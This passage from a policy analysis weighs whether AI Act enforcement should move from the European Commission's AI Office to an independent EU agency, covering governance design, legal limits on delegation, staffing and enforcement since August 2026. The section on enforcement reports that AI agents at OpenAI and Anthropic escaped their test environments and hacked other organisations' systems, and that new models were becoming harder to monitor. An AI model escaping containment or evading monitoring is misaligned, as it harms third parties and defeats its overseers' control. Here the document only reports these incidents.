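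As at AMLA, the Commission would propose candidates for the chair, Parliament would have to approve one, and the Council would make the appointment. Zenner and Koomen add stricter conditions. Applicants could not currently hold a political mandate or a Commission post at head-of-unit level or above, and they would need at least six years in a senior national enforcement job. The first condition would rule out Lucilla Sioli while she runs the AI Office, and the second would rule out most career Commission officials, including some who know the AI Act best. The conditions would distance the chair from the Commission, but excluding these candidates would be a serious drawback, especially in a field with few experienced enforcers.

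The chair would serve five years, renewable once, and could lose the post only on the same narrow grounds as AMLA's chair. This protection is much stronger than Sioli's, or than what the director of Parliament's proposed Office would have had. The possible second term weakens the protection slightly, because a chair who wants to stay needs the politicians' support again. A single longer term would avoid this problem.

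Companies could appeal first to the Board of Appeal, then to the EU's General Court and finally to the Court of Justice. The chair would have to attend hearings in Parliament, and the oversight board would publish assessments of the agency's work. Outside experts would have to disclose their ties to supervised companies and wait before advising on a former client. Zenner and Koomen admit that these checks do not fully resolve the constitutional tension of giving so much power to a body with little political oversight, so they want an eventual treaty change.

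### Other proposals

The idea of a European AI agency is older than the AI Office. Charlotte Stix outlined several versions of one in *Foundations for the future* (2021).

The current proposal most similar to the Digital Enforcement Agency is the European Digital Agency, which the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, put forward in January 2026. It could take over the Commission's enforcement of the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act's model rules, and would work with merged national regulators, as the European Central Bank does in banking supervision. Zenner and Koomen point out that CERRE's members include several companies that such an agency would supervise. These companies may want a weaker regulator, or just one whose decisions they can predict, so their membership doesn't settle whether the design is good.

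Most other plans would leave the AI Office where it is. Mariniello's March 2026 blueprint proposes an agency of 200 to 250 people for the DSA alone, because he thinks the AI rules are still changing too fast for their enforcement to be moved. The liberal Renew Europe group and the Greens in Parliament have also supported an independent enforcer for the DSA. The Robert Schuman Foundation, a French think tank, would have the Commission keep investigating competition cases while a separate authority took some of the final decisions, such as those on difficult mergers. Applied to AI, that split would keep the safety unit's expertise inside the Commission and remove only the decision on fines from the College of Commissioners.

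## The case for keeping enforcement in the Commission

In December 2025 the Commission answered national governments' questions about whether the AI Office would be independent enough for its new powers under the Digital Omnibus, and whether it would become an agency. According to its slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the new powers did not require an agency because the Commission already enforces competition law, other digital laws and the AI Act's model rules. It added that the Office would have the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, so the independence rules for those national authorities did not apply to it.

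The Commission has a track record as an enforcer. In September 2024 the Court of Justice upheld the €2.4 billion antitrust fine on Google, which the College of Commissioners had imposed without a separate agency. But competition law is an imperfect comparison, because the EU treaties give the Commission its competition powers and all 27 governments would have to agree to move them. Its powers under the AI Act come from an ordinary law, which Parliament and the Council can amend.

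The Commission based its legal argument on Article 74(8), which sets rules for how member states designate certain national authorities. The AI Act itself gives the Office its role, so the Commission concluded that the article doesn't bind the Office. That reading is probably right. But the governments had asked whether the Office would be independent enough, and the Commission mainly answered that the law didn't require it to be.

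Zenner and Koomen object that the EU legally requires national regulators, but not the Commission, to be independent. Suppose two companies sell similar chatbots, one running on the company's own model and the other on a licensed model. The AI Office supervises the first company, and a national authority supervises the second. Even if both companies break the same rule, only the national authority has a legal duty to act "independently, impartially and without bias".

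The Commission's partial defence is that national regulators need protection mainly from their own governments, and commissioners already may not take instructions from any government. Zenner and Koomen therefore slightly overstate the point when they write that no equivalent requirement applies "at all". But this rule does not protect the Office's investigators from the commissioners themselves, so most of the objection stands.

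The Commission also told the governments that it would need an estimated 53 full-time posts for the new tasks, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. If the member states kept the tasks, they would need an estimated 117 posts between them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people, probably to fill the remaining 38 posts.

Saving 64 posts is a good reason to supervise these systems at EU level, but not necessarily in the Commission. An agency would also avoid duplication between countries, although it would need some extra administrative staff.

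### Whether the rules are settled enough

Mariniello makes a stronger argument for waiting, even though he wants a separate agency for the DSA. In his 2026 paper for Bruegel, he concludes that the EU should not yet move AI enforcement out of the Commission because the rules are changing too fast. Parliament and the Council hurriedly added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the Commission proposed amending the Act three years later, before all of it applied.

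The Commission's enforcement units usually help draft new rules, which matters when the rules are changing. For example, an official in the safety unit might notice that developers can satisfy a duty with vague paperwork, and could then work with the people drafting the next amendment. An agency would have to advise another institution, which could ignore the advice. Mariniello thinks losing this influence could matter more than any case the agency brought. He is less worried about the DSA, whose obligations he does not expect to change soon, and he accepts that an agency for AI may make sense later.

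Zenner and Koomen reply that the rules will have settled by the EU's 2028–2034 budget period, because the AI provisions that matter will have applied for two years by then. They would keep policy and designation staff in the Commission and have the agency publish yearly assessments of new risks to inform lawmakers.

The rules may still not be stable after two years of enforcement. The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), six days before the Commission could start using its powers over model developers. Uuk noted in October that some MEPs already wanted to add rules on liability for harm caused by AI. A safety unit of about 40 people would also be hard to divide without leaving the agency or the Commission short of expertise.

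However, most staff would not move until several years after the EU decided to create the agency. If the EU passed the founding law in 2028 and setup took as long as it is taking for AMLA, the agency would be fully running in about 2032. Mariniello's argument is therefore a better reason to delay moving staff than to delay the decision.

### How much an EU agency may decide

The case law on EU agencies began with a 1958 ruling by the Court of Justice. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let outside bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the charges. The Court ruled that an institution could hand clearly defined executive tasks to an outside body, but not wide discretion that amounted to making policy, because the body would then be making political choices that the treaties had not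 entrusted to it.

The Court loosened this limit in 2014. The United Kingdom had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to restrict short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) in an emergency, and the Court upheld that power. Mariniello explains that the judgment allows an agency some discretion if objective criteria and specific conditions limit that discretion and courts can review the result. The argument for delegation is stronger when the task needs technical expertise.

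Parliament and the Council relied on this greater freedom in 2024, when they allowed the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) to select high-risk financial firms for supervision, issue binding decisions and impose fines. This precedent shows what EU lawmakers consider legal, but it is weaker evidence of what judges will accept, because AMLA has not yet imposed a fine that a company could challenge.

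Mariniello separates technical work, such as investigations, from decisions that require policy judgement. The table applies his distinction to the AI Office's tasks.

| Task | Judgement needed | Could an agency do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting documents and testing models | Little, since officials are gathering facts | Yes |
| Finding that a developer gave false information | Little | Yes |
| Setting a fine | Some, within the legal maximum | Yes, with clear criteria for the amount |
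| Deciding whether a developer has reduced a systemic risk enough | A lot, since the Act sets no exact level of acceptable risk | Probably only with more detailed criteria |
| Taking a model off the market | A lot, since many businesses may depend on it | Uncertain |
| Designating a model below the computing threshold as a systemic risk | A lot | Safer to leave with the Commission |

Suppose the developer with a turnover of €20 billion releases a model that can find security flaws in software, and adds a filter that blocks 95 of every 100 harmful requests in tests. Measuring that rate is technical work, but whether it is high enough depends on how much damage the other five requests could do and how useful the model is to people defending their systems. Two competent engineers could therefore agree on the measurement and disagree about whether the developer has complied.

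Mariniello thinks the Meroni risk is lower for the AI Act than for the DMA, because the AI enforcer mostly checks whether products meet set standards. That describes his example, the duty to keep information about a model's training up to date, better than it describes enforcement for the most powerful models. For those models, the most important part of enforcement is probably judging whether a company has reduced systemic risks adequately, which he himself describes as complex and possibly subjective.

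His design for a DSA agency offers a partial solution. The Commission would have the final word on broad principles, and the agency would turn them into technical measures and audit standards. For AI, the Commission might set minimum results for certain safety tests, while the agency decided whether each developer had met them. This would reduce the legal risk, but the Commission could still set a low standard under foreign pressure. It would at least have to lower the standard for every developer, which is harder than quietly sparing one.

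### What a move would cost

Moving enforcement to a new agency would take years. Mariniello, using AMLA as his benchmark, expects a DSA agency to take three to four years to set up. During the move, the AI Office would have to keep enforcing the Act while its staff decided whether to transfer. Companies might also dispute which body was responsible for open cases. The new agency could be better protected from interference but weaker at enforcement in its first few years.

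Appointments could cause further trouble. Zenner and Koomen list several earlier disputes:

- the promotion of Martin Selmayr, chief of staff to the Commission's president, to its top civil service post in 2018
- the contested nomination of the chief prosecutor at the European Public Prosecutor's Office
- the Commission's alleged attempt to install one of its own people as European Data Protection Supervisor
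- Ireland's appointment of a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner.

These cases show that a legally independent body can still have a politically contested head, but they are not a strong argument for the current arrangement. Selmayr's promotion took place inside the Commission, and the alleged attempt over the data protection post was also the Commission's. The AI Office avoids public fights over who leads it partly because the Commission chooses its head without a hearing in Parliament.

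An agency would also give national governments more influence. Under the Digital Enforcement Agency plan, the Council would appoint the chair and the five other full-time members of the executive board, each of the five from a different country. In Mariniello's proposed DSA agency, the heads of national authorities would sit on a separate general board. A government that wanted to protect a company could lobby over appointments or through officials it had sent to work at the agency.

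This risk is real, but governments already influence the Commission. A board member with a fixed term, who doesn't need governments to approve laws or a budget, would have less reason to do them favours, except perhaps to win a second term.

An agency might also stay closer to the Commission than its founding law suggests. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that most decentralised EU agencies keep strong ties to the Commission department they regard as their parent. For an AI agency, that would probably be DG CNECT. Close ties would help preserve expertise but could also leave in place some of the political influence the agency was supposed to remove.

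### Safeguards without a full transfer

Novelli and his co-authors compare three ways to organise AI enforcement at EU level. A Commission department could do everything, which is mostly how the AI Office is set up. Alternatively, an agency could take over, or a department could share the work with one or more agencies. They prefer the shared model because they think it best balances the strengths and weaknesses of the other two.

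Novelli and colleagues also point out that outsiders may not know what the Office recommended or how outside experts influenced its advice, even when a company challenges the Commission's decision in court. They therefore want the Commission to document and disclose the Office's contributions to the detailed rules the Commission adopts under the Act. Similar disclosure for enforcement decisions could show whether the safety unit had recommended a fine that the commissioners then dropped. The Commission would have to delay publication or remove business secrets, but it could disclose the Office's advice without creating an agency.

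They also consider turning the Office into an interinstitutional service, which would detach it from the Commission's administration without necessarily giving it legal personality. The model would be CERT-EU, which handles computer emergencies for the EU institutions. They see it as a serious drawback that such services mostly support other institutions and don't regulate companies. This change could give the Office more distance from the commissioners but make it worse at enforcement.

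Ryan and co-authors propose a taskforce of senior officials from the relevant Commission departments. According to Zenner and Koomen, it would require no new law but would only coordinate enforcement. It might keep two departments from duplicating work, but a commissioner could still block a case.

Protected funding and a fixed term for the head, both features of the agency plans, might also work inside the Commission. The EU could charge AI developers a fee like the DSA's and reserve the money for the Office. The Commission could give the Office's head a fixed term by amending its 2024 decision. But it could reverse that amendment just as easily, so a term written into the AI Act would give better protection.

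Another possible safeguard is to require the Office to open a case when there is reasonable suspicion of a breach. An early Council draft of the Omnibus included this duty for the AI systems the Office supervises. The next draft only allowed the Office to start an investigation, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The duty would have made it harder to leave a case unopened for political reasons, but it would also have forced a small staff to spend time on minor breaches. Officials could still have disagreed about what counts as reasonable suspicion.

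### Enforcement since August 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its powers over developers began.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers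 of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. The Office also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

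In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November the Commission had asked for more details, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

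On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Axel Voss, the German MEP whose office Zenner runs, had already criticised the Commission's response, even though he belongs to the same party as von der Leyen. According to Uuk's October summary, he told a POLITICO podcast that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. This was an early judgement, because the Commission had held its powers for only about two months by then. He complained mainly about speed and did not accuse anyone of blocking a case.

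#### Gaps in the law

The biggest obstacle in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases may be the AI Act itself. It exempts research and, generally, testing before a model's release. Both companies were testing models when the incidents happened, so lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a court rejected that theory, an independent agency would lose the case too, and only Parliament and the Council could change the exemption.

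Three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two MEPs and several researchers warned EU leaders in an open letter in November that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, for example about computing power and test results. The Commission can already demand access to models, so the problem is partly a lack of expertise.

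#### Too few staff

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). More than 30 companies received the first requests, so the unit had roughly one person per company. AMLA plans to have about ten per company. The comparison is rough, because many of the companies that received requests do not need close supervision and other parts of the Office can help. Still, the gap is large enough to explain slow work without political interference.

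An agency that collected its own fees could hire more people, but so could the Commission if lawmakers gave it the money. Staffing is partly political, because leaders can weaken enforcement by leaving posts unfilled, without blocking a case. The Office's recent recruitment makes deliberate neglect less likely, though the Commission may still have planned for too few people.

An agency for AI alone could also worsen coordination between the Commission's AI and platform enforcers, which is already poor. In December 2025 the Commission told governments that cooperation between them was assured because both belong to the Commission, but Zenner and Koomen write that the teams have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes. According to Uuk's October newsletter, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface has recommended that the teams connect their risk assessments for ChatGPT, which the Commission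 now also regulates as a very large search engine under the DSA. An agency that enforced both the AI Act and the DSA might help, although putting the teams in the same institution has not been enough so far.

#### Political control

There is little public evidence that commissioners have held back AI cases. The Office sent its first requests for information, including to American companies, a month after Trump threatened tariffs over the EU's fine on Google, and Regnier publicly raised the possibility of a recall soon afterwards. But formal proceedings or a large fine would be more likely to provoke retaliation than a request for information, and the Commission had announced neither against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December.

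That delay has ordinary explanations, since the companies' replies were still under review and the law was unclear. According to Uuk, the *New York Times* reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen AI regulation, because doing so might cause economic and geopolitical harm. This is evidence of political caution about new laws, which the Commission would still propose even if an agency enforced the existing ones.
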